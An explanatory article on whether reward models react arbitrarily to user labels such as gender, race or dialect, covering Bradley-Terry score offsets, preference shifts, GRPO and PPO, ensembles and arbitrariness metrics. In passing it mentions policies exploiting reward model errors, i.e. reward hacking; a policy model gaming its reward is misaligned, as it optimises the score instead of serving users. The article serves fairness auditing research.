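# Can ensembles and consistency checks detect reward models that react arbitrarily to user labels?

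## Reward models, user labels and what counts as an arbitrary reaction

A reward model is a language model trained to grade answers. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the score. A high score means the model predicts that the people (or AI systems) whose judgments it was trained on would like the response. Companies that build chatbots use these scores in a later stage of training, in which the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

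A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, and prompts often contain information about the user. If a tester changes only "I am a man" to "I am a woman", the score of the same answer can rise in one reward model and fall in another. Some of these changes make sense because different people sometimes need different answers, but others serve no purpose, and no developer chose them. A tester might detect the purposeless changes by comparing one reward model's scores before and after the label is swapped, or by comparing how several reward models react to the same swap.

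### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reward models matter mostly because of their role in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described the version of RLHF that OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats RLHF as one part of a longer process that now also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RLHF starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, then proceeds in three steps.

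1. Collect preferences. People read a prompt with two or more responses and mark which response is better. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and its data for this step covered some 33,000 prompts.
2. Fit a reward model. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and train it until the responses that people chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected.
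3. Train the policy. The policy is the language model that will become the chatbot. It writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scores well.

In an invented example, the prompt is "How do I stop rice from sticking?" Response A tells the user to rinse the rice, measure the water and leave the lid on for ten minutes after cooking. Response B tells the user to buy a better pot. The reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5.

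These numbers get their meaning from a model of pairwise choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge picking one item over another depends only on the difference between the two strengths. For a prompt *x*, a chosen response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

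where *r* is the score and the average runs over all the comparisons in the data. In words: subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, turn the margin into a probability between 0 and 1, and penalise the reward model according to how little probability it gave to the choice that the person actually made. In the rice example the margin is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.82 that a judge picks A. If the judge did pick A, the loss is about 0.20. If the judge picked B, it is about 1.70, and training would push the two scores towards each other. Only the margin enters the formula, so adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, and the loss never compares scores across different prompts.

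### How a user label reaches the reward model

A user label is any text that tells the model something about the user, such as gender, race, age, mood or a psychological profile. The simplest kind is a sentence, such as "I am a woman." or "I am black.", which Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) used in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They put the sentence in front of the response instead of in the prompt. People don't write this way, but they treat the method as a diagnostic tool and point out that similar cues can reach a deployed system from earlier conversation, the system prompt or a user profile.

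The system prompt is a block of instructions that a company places before the conversation, normally out of the user's sight. It might contain the line "The user is a concerned mother", an example from *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave six commercial language models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. The models' descriptions of groups showed more bias when the information was in the system prompt. The experiment tested chatbots, not reward models, but it is a reason to vary a label's position separately.

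Stored memory is a newer route by which information about a user can reach a model. Assistants such as ChatGPT keep facts about a user between conversations, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) distinguishes facts the user asked the system to remember from those it inferred and stored unprompted. An ordinary reward model computes a score *R*(*q*, *y*) from a query and a response. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes one that computes *R*(*q*, *y*, *M*), with the user's memories *M* as an explicit input, and also tests existing reward models with the memories pasted into the context. Stored profiles can also impair language models that only answer questions. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding user profiles to memory significantly changed the performance of 11 out of 15 models on tests of emotional understanding, nearly always for the worse.

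Text can also label a user implicitly, through a first name that suggests a gender and often an ethnicity, or through dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rule-based translation to turn the prompts and responses of 1,843 test items from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, into African American Language. On average, the 17 reward models they tested scored the better response higher 4 percentage points less often than on the original text. The effect of dialect is harder to isolate than that of a sentence about gender, because translation changes words throughout the text. Some of the drop may come from awkward phrasing introduced by the translation rather than from the dialect as people write it.

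### What makes a reaction arbitrary

If a reward model's score changes when only the user label changes, the model is sensitive to that label, but its reaction may not be arbitrary. A reaction is arbitrary if the user's needs don't justify it and it depends on an accident of training, so that it would probably not appear again if the developers retrained the model.

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) found that different public reward models moved their scores in opposite directions for the same psychological profiles. They concluded that the models "are reacting to user labels in arbitrary ways depending on training". They also propose a standard called state-invariance, under which the same response to the same question should get the same score whoever the user is. Their analogy is a teacher, who should adapt to an anxious student but should not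 be rated lower because the student is anxious.

Applied strictly, this standard is too demanding. Harry and colleagues also want chatbots to adapt their answers, with reassurance for a panicking student and brisk engagement for a confident one. But a policy in RLHF learns to adapt only if the reward for an answer depends on who asked. If each answer has to score the same for both students, the same answer scores highest for both, and training doesn't teach the policy to treat them differently. Good training therefore requires some sensitivity to labels. Kumar and colleagues concede something similar when they write that the existence of this bias "is not inherently problematic".

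A more workable standard sorts prompts by whether the label should matter. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male), and put each pair into one of three classes.

- Invariant pairs should get the same answer. Their example is cooking instructions for a black or a white user. Names and pronouns may differ, but the advice, depth, tone and assumed ability should not. There are 1,737 of these.
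- Dependent pairs should get different answers. A request for notable female filmmakers and a request for notable male filmmakers call for different lists of people. A pair also belongs here if the label changes a health or risk assessment, or makes one version of the question factually impossible. There are 379.
- Agnostic pairs may get either. Someone who wants advice before a blind date could reasonably receive an answer that takes gender into account or one that does not. There are 466.

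A reward model should score a list of women directors highly under one filmmaker prompt and poorly under the other, but a similar change in score on the rice question would be unjustified. Deciding which reactions are justified is a judgment, and Demir and colleagues call their class labels contestable normative claims. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned the classes under a fixed policy that they had developed with domain experts. Another team could draw the boundary differently, particularly around health questions, and some reactions classed as unjustified would then count as justified without any change in the reward model.

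Users' stated preferences could also justify tailoring, but they do not always favour more of it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their memories and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time. When the instructions told the chatbot to personalise wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The automatic evaluators, including existing reward models, chose the personalised answer substantially more often than the users did. The percentages do not describe everyday use, because the study selected query pairs where memory made a large difference to the answer. The results still suggest that a reward model can respond to real and relevant information about a user and be wrong about what that user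 wants.

The smallest kind of accident covered by the definition is the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the training examples. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. On a scale from 1 to 20, the ten scores for a single response typically had a standard deviation of about 2. Part of this variation was a uniform shift in scores, which does not affect rankings. The margin between the better and the worse response varied less, and barely varied on reasoning questions. The study shows that the seed can change scores in general, but it did not swap user labels and so does not show how much the seed changes reactions to them.

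The choice of base model, the language model from which developers build the reward model, is a bigger source of arbitrary differences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma, two families of open models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and quantity of the preference data. Changing only the pretraining seed can also change which responses a reward model prefers. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time, although their accuracy on familiar data was about the same.

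Kumar and colleagues blame the preference data. They found reactions to race and gender sentences in reward models built on seven different language models, and inferred that the common dataset was responsible. Their summary figures average the size of the reaction across the seven and drop its sign, so they cannot show whether all seven leaned the same way, as one would expect if the data were the only cause. The training objective also contributes, mainly because it doesn't specify how the model should treat labels. The Bradley-Terry loss rewards correct rankings within a prompt and has no term that trains the reward model to ignore a label, so unless the comparisons happen to determine how the model reacts to a label, other accidental factors will. Demir and colleagues cite methods that add a penalty or a fairness constraint to the objective to make the model ignore labels.

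Whether a reaction survives retraining depends on what the retraining changes. A reaction might persist across ten new seeds but disappear with a new base model. It might also survive every such change, because annotators everywhere share the prejudice behind it. All 17 reward models in *Rejected Dialects* were less accurate on the African American Language items, 12 of them by a statistically significant amount. A drop in accuracy that common is hard to attribute to chance in one training run, so although it is unjustified, it is not arbitrary under the definition used here.

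Even this depends on the test material. When Mire and colleagues compared the raw scores of the responses, all 17 models scored the White Mainstream English versions higher on average than the machine translations into African American Language. On a second set of texts, which people had written and translated, only six of the same 17 models did. The other eleven scored the African American Language versions higher, two of them too slightly to count. The human-written texts had no prompt, which is unusual for a reward model's input and which Mire and colleagues list as a limitation.

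### Consistency checks and ensembles

A consistency check tests one reward model. The tester performs a label swap, changing only the user label, and compares the scores or rankings before and after. Suppose the model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 0.5 when the rice question includes "I am a man", and at 1.4 and 0.6 when it includes "I am a woman". The score gap for A is −0.6. The margin between the two responses has shrunk from 1.5 to 0.8, so the preference shift is −0.7, though A still scores higher. The test needs no retraining or human judges, but its results can depend on wording unrelated to the label. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), researchers put the same test items into a different prompt template. On StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, one of the bias scores changed sign for two of the five reward models,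 and between 13% and 23% of the individual choices between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped sentence changed.

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same inputs and differ in random seed, base model or training data. Researchers have mostly used ensembles to stop a policy from exploiting the errors of a single reward model. For user labels, the relevant measure is how widely the members' score changes vary after one label swap, or whether some members raise the score while others lower it. This measure directly addresses the question about retraining, because each member is in effect another training run. But it only captures accidents of training that differ between members. For example, comparing ten reward models trained on the same preference data with different seeds can't show how their reactions would change if different annotators had supplied the data.

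Neither test measures arbitrariness by itself. A consistency check detects any sensitivity to labels, so it will flag the filmmaker prompts as readily as the rice question. A reward model with no such sensitivity would pass perfectly but be useless for dependent pairs. An ensemble will show no disagreement if its members all learned the same prejudice from the same annotators, but it may show plenty on the blind-date question, where either reaction is acceptable. To get evidence of arbitrariness, a tester has to combine the two methods by running label swaps on invariant pairs through reward models that differ in some known respect. If the models react in opposite directions, at least some of the reactions depend on that difference, and none is justified if the pairs were correctly judged invariant.

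## What a score difference between two user labels measures

The obvious way to test whether two reward models react to a label in opposite directions is to compare their score gaps. A score gap is the change in one response's score when the label changes. It is simple to compute but easy to misread, because the usual training method leaves part of it undetermined. Two reward models can have opposite score gaps and still rank every answer in the same order.

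### Why training leaves the score gap free

In the rice example, adding 10 to both scores left the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, and the same holds for any constant under any prompt. Take a trained reward model *r* and build a second one, *r*\*, by adding a number *c*(*x*) to every score under prompt *x*. The number can differ between prompts, but every response to one prompt gets the same amount. The margin in the second model is

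$$r^{*}(x,y^{+}) - r^{*}(x,y^{-}) = [r(x,y^{+}) + c(x)] - [r(x,y^{-}) + c(x)] = r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})$$

The two models have the same loss on every comparison, so the preference data cannot favour one over the other. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) treats such reward functions as equivalent. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that rankings and pairwise accuracy within a prompt are also the same. A benchmark such as RewardBench, which compares responses to the same prompt, would therefore give both models the same result.

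A user label is normally part of the prompt. Let *x* be the prompt without the label and *x*′ the prompt with it. The loss treats them as two separate prompts, and nothing in it ties *c*(*x*′) to *c*(*x*). The score gap for response A in the second model is

$$r^{*}(x',A) - r^{*}(x,A) = [r(x',A) - r(x,A)] + [c(x') - c(x)]$$

The last bracket can be any number, so the score gap can be any number, positive or negative, without raising the training loss.

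Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the label in front of the response. Both versions then share the same prompt, so the prompt's constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. An audit that puts the label in the prompt has to account for the difference between the two prompts' constants.

### The preference shift

The preference shift compares margins instead of scores:

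$$[r(x',A) - r(x',B)] - [r(x,A) - r(x,B)]$$

The constant *c*(*x*′) appears twice with opposite signs in the first bracket, as does *c*(*x*) in the second, so both cancel. Rearranging the terms shows that the preference shift is A's score gap minus B's, which measures the part of the label's effect that differs between the two responses.

In an invented example, three reward models all give response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1 when the prompt has no user label. Adding the label changes their scores as follows.

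| | Score of A | Score of B | Gap for A | Gap for B | Margin | Probability that a judge picks A | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, no label | 2 | 1 | | | 1 | 0.73 | |
| Model 1, label | 3 | 2 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Model 2, label | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Model 3, label | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 | −0.2 | 0.45 | −1.2 |

Models 1 and 2 both still favour A by exactly as much as before, but a tester who looked only at score gaps would report that they react in opposite ways. Model 3 is the only one whose preference changed, but the tester might average its gaps over the two responses, get zero, and conclude that it ignores the label. The opposite movements that Harry and colleagues found in public reward models were also movements in scores, so they need the same scrutiny.

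Each preference shift applies to only one pair of responses. The shift can be zero for A and B but large for C and D, so a tester needs many pairs. The shift may also be unreliable, because the loss constrains margins only on prompts in the preference data. If annotators never saw a prompt with this label, the network extrapolates the margin under it. That extrapolation may well be an accident of training, which is what an audit is meant to detect.

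Score differences are also hard to compare across reward models because the models score on different scales. In *reward-lens* (2026), typical margins were 4 to 10 units for one public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.02 to 0.10 for another, ArmoRM. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports an average occupational bias of 26.975 for one reward model and 0.002 for another, and attributes the contrast to score scales, not to bias. ArmoRM's training may partly explain its small margins. Its developers multiplied the margins by a trainable factor, initially 100, inside the loss. If that factor stayed near 100, a margin of 0.02 to 0.10 corresponds to 2 to 10 on the loss's scale.

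Rescaling a model's scores by a positive factor never changes the sign of a preference shift, so testers can compare signs across models directly. To compare sizes, they should first divide each shift by something like that model's typical margin.

### Which uses of the scores depend on the offset

Whether the offset does any harm depends on what developers do with the scores. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the policy writes several responses to one prompt. As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out, the algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

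$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

A constant added to every score raises the group mean by the same amount, so subtracting the mean removes it. If A and B make up the whole group, A gets +1 and B gets −1 without the label, and models 1 and 2 give the same values with the label. With the label, model 3 gives A −1 and B +1, so training would push the policy towards B for users with this label. Demir and colleagues also distinguish a shift shared by all responses to a prompt, which GRPO removes, from a preference among the responses, which it does not remove. The gaps they measured in Skywork-Reward-V2 contained both.

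Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, model 3's margin of 0.2 under the label trains the policy as hard as a margin of 1 would. For the same reason, a label that shrinks every margin by the same factor has no effect on GRPO, although its preference shift is not zero. A variant called Dr. GRPO also subtracts the mean, so offsets still cancel, but it skips the division. Under Dr. GRPO, model 3 would give A −0.1 and B +0.1 with the label, and A +0.5 and B −0.5 without it.

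Offsets affect proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm, differently. PPO searches for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Adding *c*(*x*) to the scores raises that average by the mean of *c*(*x*) over the training prompts. The policy does not affect which prompts are used, so the increase is the same for every policy and does not change which one is best.

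The offset can make training harder. PPO compares each response's score with a forecast from a second network, the value network, which has to learn the typical score for every prompt, including the offset. Suppose it has learned to expect 1.5 for the unlabelled prompt and expects the same with the label. Under model 2, A then scores 1 below the forecast and B scores 2 below, so PPO lowers the probability of both, including A, the better response. A poor forecast need not change the average update because, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains, different baselines give policy gradients with the same expected value but different variances. The updates do become noisier until the value network learns the offset.

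Wu and colleagues conclude that two reward models with identical preference information can lead to different results under PPO. They also show that the offset is not needed in the first place. If the baseline is the policy's own average reward, the policy gradient for one prompt can be written using only differences between pairs of responses:

$$\sum_{y_1, y_2} \big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)\, \pi(y_2)\, \nabla \pi(y_1)$$

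Here π(*y*) is the probability that the policy writes response *y*. They used this formula to build an algorithm called P3O, which samples two responses per prompt and uses their score difference. Offsets cancel in P3O, and also in direct preference optimisation (DPO) when a reward model ranks the policy's own responses. P3O achieved a better trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model than PPO did. But P3O and PPO also differ in other ways, including whether they update token by token, so the comparison does not show how much of PPO's disadvantage came from offsets.

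Offsets matter most when developers compare scores between prompts. Suppose a developer keeps every answer that scores above 1.5 as training data. Without the label, all three models in the example score A above the cutoff and B below it. With the label, model 1 scores both answers above it, model 2 scores neither above it, and model 3 scores only B above it. Models 1 and 2 rank the answers the same way, but filtering with model 1 fills the dataset with answers to these users, while filtering with model 2 removes them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list the same effect for keeping a top fraction of answers across prompts. An offset doesn't change which of several answers to the same prompt scores highest.

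It is unclear how much such filtering changes the final chatbot. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered one pool of training data twice, once by raw scores and once by scores with each prompt's average subtracted. Only 30% of the examples in each selection also appeared in the other. Policies trained on the two selections performed about equally well, but the AI judges were so inconsistent when the order of the answers changed that the test could neither establish a difference nor rule one out.

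The offset also undermines a natural fairness test, comparing the average reward of a chatbot's answers to women with the average for its answers to men. The two averages come from different prompts, so they can differ even if the answers are equally good. Demir and colleagues avoid this by swapping the gendered words in the answers written for men and scoring them under the women's prompt, alongside the answers written for women, so that both sets carry the same offset. They then repeat the comparison under the men's prompt.

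### Reward models that learn from absolute ratings

Some developers train reward models to predict ratings, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4, instead of choices between two answers. The loss is then usually the squared error between score and rating, and adding a constant to every score under a prompt can now change it. If a model's errors on the prompt average zero, adding *c* raises the average squared error by *c*². Training therefore pulls the average score under each prompt towards the average rating, and a score difference between two user labels is a prediction that raters would have rated the same answer higher for one user than for the other.

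This works only if raters scored answers to prompts with the label. Otherwise, the score level under the label is again an extrapolation. The raters' own prejudice could also affect the scores through their ratings.

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which mixes the two kinds of training. They started from a Bradley-Terry reward model, froze it, and fitted 19 outputs to absolute ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They then added a small network, the gate, that computes a weight for each output from the prompt, and trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss. The final score is the weighted sum of the outputs, after a correction for verbosity.

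A label in the prompt can therefore change the final score through the weights alone. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two outputs, that A gets 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, and B gets 0.6 and 0.7. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.63. If a label moves the weights to 0.5 and 0.5, A drops to 0.60 and B rises to 0.65, so the ranking reverses even though the predicted ratings are the same. The weights are never negative and always add up to one, so the score stays within the range of the corrected outputs, which limits the offset but doesn't remove it.

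Modrzejewski and Radzikowski offer indirect evidence that the gate adds variation between prompts. They measured the share of variance in scores that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers, the share was 0.81 for ArmoRM's final score and 0.51 for its helpfulness output alone. It was about zero for the human ratings, meaning that the average rating varied little from prompt to prompt.

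Even 0.51 is far from the human figure. The public models trained on ratings do not clearly differ from those trained on pairs, since the share ran from 0.34 to 0.57 in three rating models and from 0.45 to 0.64 in three pair models. A controlled experiment found a clearer difference. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters five times with each loss, changing the random seed. The share ranged from 0.29 to 0.35 with ratings and from 0.46 to 0.64 with Bradley-Terry. We would expect the wider spread if the Bradley-Terry loss leaves prompt levels to chance. But some of the difference comes from the training settings, which were not the same for the two losses. When they gave the Bradley-Terry models the settings of the rating models, the average share fell from 0.54 to 0.41.

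### Do reward models learn a common scale anyway?

The offset argument shows that the loss permits arbitrary offsets between prompts, but a real network may not learn them. The network scores every prompt with the same weights rather than storing a separate constant for each, and two prompts that differ by a single word go through nearly the same computation. A large score gap between them might therefore be informative even though the loss does not constrain it.

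There is good evidence that prompt levels are not random. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five chatbots and averaged their scores. They note that this average is formally "not identified" under the Bradley-Terry model. Yet for one of their three Bradley-Terry reward models, a linear formula that used only a numerical summary of the prompt explained 46% to 59% of the variation in the average on new prompts. They speculate that this is because reward models are trained on many prompts with few responses each, which encourages a single scale, or because some responses, such as refusals, score low on every prompt.

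However, a level can be predictable without being meaningful. If a reward model added 1 to the score whenever the prompt mentioned a woman, the same kind of formula could predict the increase.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a stronger test by checking the levels against human ratings. For each of six public reward models, they pooled four answers to each of 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. The kept answers had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then estimated each prompt's level from separate responses and subtracted it from the scores, which left every ranking within a prompt unchanged. Average helpfulness fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and the two largest drops were in models trained on pairs. Prompt levels evidently contain real information, even in models whose training loss did not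 require it.

That information mostly concerns how well an answer fits its question. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one generic instruction, the correlation of average scores with average human ratings across prompts fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. In a label swap on an invariant pair, the answer is fixed and fits both prompts equally well, so information about fit would produce no score gap. Any gap must come from something else, which could be a learned prejudice, a harmless offset or a reaction to the wording.

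The last of these is easy to check. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reworded prompts without changing the task, the score of the same answer moved by an average of 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations, depending on the reward model. A label swap that moves the score by that much has no more effect than an ordinary paraphrase. A much larger gap is evidence that the reward model is sensitive to the label, and it matters directly to a developer who filters data by absolute score. But it doesn't show which answers the model favours for that user, because models 1 and 2 in the example could have gaps of any size and keep the same ranking. To find out whether two reward models would train a GRPO policy in different directions, a tester has to compare their preferences among the same responses.

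## What disagreement between reward models can and cannot show

When two reward models shift their preferences in opposite directions after a user label changes, often neither is more accurate, so a developer can't use accuracy to choose between them. Statisticians met this problem in other kinds of model long ago. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) recounts that in 2001 Leo Breiman retrained a small neural network 100 times from different starting values and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. This became known as the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

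Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally good models give conflicting predictions on the same input, and it can affect some groups more than others. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) reports that, in a dataset on violent reoffending, 72.9% of African-Americans received conflicting predictions from models within a 1% error tolerance, compared with 37.2% of Caucasians.

### From classifiers to reward models

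Most of this theory concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, but it also applies to reward models, because predicting which of two responses a judge will pick is a two-class classification problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences. A reward model's held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons not used in training in which it scores the preferred response higher, which *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, calls pairwise accuracy.

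The Rashomon set contains every model that performs about as well as some reference model. For reward models, with a tolerance ε, that gives

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, r : \text{Acc}(r) \geq \text{Acc}(r_{\text{ref}}) - \epsilon \,\}$$

Researchers can't list every neural network in such a set, so they sample from it by retraining with different seeds and discarding the models that do worse than the tolerance allows. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that the measured conflict varied considerably with the performance metric used to define the set. With reward models, the choice of test comparisons probably matters just as much. If few test prompts mention the user, a model can enter the set however it reacts to user labels.

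Perfect agreement between reward models on the test comparisons would not show that they react to user labels in the same way. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that for any two-class classifier there is another that predicts the same class everywhere, but whose underlying score responds to small input changes in a completely different way, except close to the decision boundary. The paper also reports this kind of difference in trained models. On a German credit dataset, models of similar accuracy agreed on average on fewer than two of the five features that most influenced their decisions. A user label is a small change to a prompt, so two reward models could rank every held-out pair alike and still react to the label in opposite ways.

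### Measures of conflict

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, fine-tuned one language model 40 times to detect toxic text. They changed only the random seed and kept the 35 versions that performed well enough. Their arbitrariness metric is the share of inputs on which at least two models in the set conflict:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } h_1, h_2 \text{ in the set have } h_1(x_i) \neq h_2(x_i)\big]$$

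Arbitrariness was 34.2% over four test datasets, but an average pair of models disagreed on only 8.3% of inputs. The first figure is much higher because an input counts as arbitrary if even one of the 35 models disagrees with the rest. On inputs where the models conflicted, the minority averaged about 14% of them, or five models. Adding models can raise arbitrariness but never lower it, so its values for three reward models and for thirty are not comparable. The models also conflicted on some sentences that human annotators had judged unanimously, so ambiguous text does not explain all the conflicts.

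Self-consistency avoids the dependence on ensemble size. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define it as the probability that two models from the same training process agree on a given input. If *B*₀ of *B* models predict one class and *B*₁ predict the other, the estimate is

$$\widehat{SC} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

With many models, self-consistency runs from about 0.5, when the models split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on resampled versions of COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. For nearly a quarter of the people in the test set, self-consistency was about 0.5, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which model one picked.

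A tester can apply either metric to label swaps by replacing the predicted class with the sign of the preference shift. Suppose a tester runs ten reward models on the same swap and the same two responses, and eight shift towards A and two towards B. The swap counts as arbitrary under the metric of Gomez and colleagues, and its self-consistency is 0.64.

Signs have a drawback, which Hsu and Calmon point out for predicted classes. Two models that give a class probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 count as being in full conflict, although they hardly differ. Preference shifts of −0.01 and +0.01 would count the same way. Hsu and Calmon therefore propose Rashomon Capacity, which uses the probabilities themselves:

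$$m_C(x) = 2^{C(x)}, \qquad C(x) = \sup_{P}\, \inf_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim P}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h(x)\,\|\,q\big)$$

Here *q* is a central prediction, placed as close as possible to the models' predictions, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures each model's distance from it in bits. *P* is the set of weights on the models that makes the average distance largest. The capacity is 1 if all the models give identical probabilities, and it equals the number of classes if each class has a model that is certain of it. Two models at 0.49 and 0.51 have a capacity of 1.0002, and two at 0.1 and 0.9 have a capacity of 1.44.

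The Bradley-Terry formula turns each reward model's margin into a probability, so a tester can compute the capacity for each version of the prompt. But comparing the two capacities can miss a reaction, because each one measures only how far the models' preferences differ under one prompt. If a label moves one model's probability for A from 0.6 to 0.4 and another's from 0.4 to 0.6, both models reverse their preference but the capacity stays the same. The capacity also depends on each model's score scale, which would need adjusting first.

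Equal accuracy permits conflict but doesn't guarantee much of it. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 scoring models for prisoners released in Catalonia. The models weighted the prisoners' characteristics quite differently, yet two randomly chosen models agreed on 91% of cases, and most conflicts involved people near the decision boundary. Singh and Castillo also derived the lowest agreement that a given error rate allows. For *K* models that misclassify an average of μ members' worth of votes per case, with δ the fractional part of μ, average self-consistency is at least

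$$1 - \frac{\mu(K-\mu) - \delta(1-\delta)}{K(K-1)/2}$$

For ten reward models with an average accuracy of 80%, μ is 2 and the minimum agreement between them is 64%. This minimum applies to their preferences on the test comparisons. It doesn't limit how much their preference shifts can conflict, because ordinary test comparisons contain no label swaps.

### The shared part and the separate part of a reaction

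For one label swap and one pair of responses, member *m*'s preference shift has two parts:

$$\Delta_m = b + d_m$$

The shared part, *b*, is the average shift over all the reward models that the training process could have produced. The separate part, *d<sub>m</sub>*, is whatever is peculiar to member *m*, and it averages zero over those possible models. Subtracting one member's shift from another's gives

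$$\Delta_1 - \Delta_2 = (b + d_1) - (b + d_2) = d_1 - d_2$$

so the shared part cancels. The same happens in the usual estimate of spread, the sample variance of the *M* shifts:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\Delta_m - \bar{\Delta})^2$$

Disagreement between reward models estimates how widely the separate parts of their shifts vary and contains no information about *b*, the part they share. In an invented example, three reward models have shifts of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and another three have shifts of −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Both ensembles have a standard deviation of 0.1, even though the first has learned a strong reaction to the label and the second has learned almost none.

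Conflict in sign behaves a little differently, because a large shared part suppresses it. If the separate parts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 and *b* is zero, half the members shift each way. If *b* is 1, only about 2% shift towards B. The training process is equally erratic in both cases, but a tester who counted signs would conclude it was far more reliable in the second.

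The reaction to labels that the ensemble's members share appears in the average shift, which is the result of a consistency check averaged over the members. A tester who has swapped the labels already has the data to calculate this average, and should report it next to the spread of the members' shifts. Neither number shows whether the shared reaction is justified.

This limit also applies beyond user labels. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that current methods for estimating a model's uncertainty are incomplete because they leave out errors common to all the models. They trained an ensemble of neural networks on noisy data from a known curve. Where the curve was hardest to learn, the networks systematically missed it, but the ensemble's uncertainty estimate stayed low. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) ran into the same limit while trying to repair models in *Resolving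 Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. Their method finds pairs of models that disagree and corrects the one with the worse record on held-out data. Biases that the models share produce no disagreement for this method to find, so they added a separate step that compares each model with the true outcomes nearby.

If two models give substantially different probabilities over a large enough group of inputs, at least one of them is wrong there, and *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) proves that developers can always improve such a pair of models. Finding out which model is wrong normally takes outcome data. An invariant pair of prompts is an exception because the reward should not change between them, so two reward models that shift clearly in opposite directions are both wrong.

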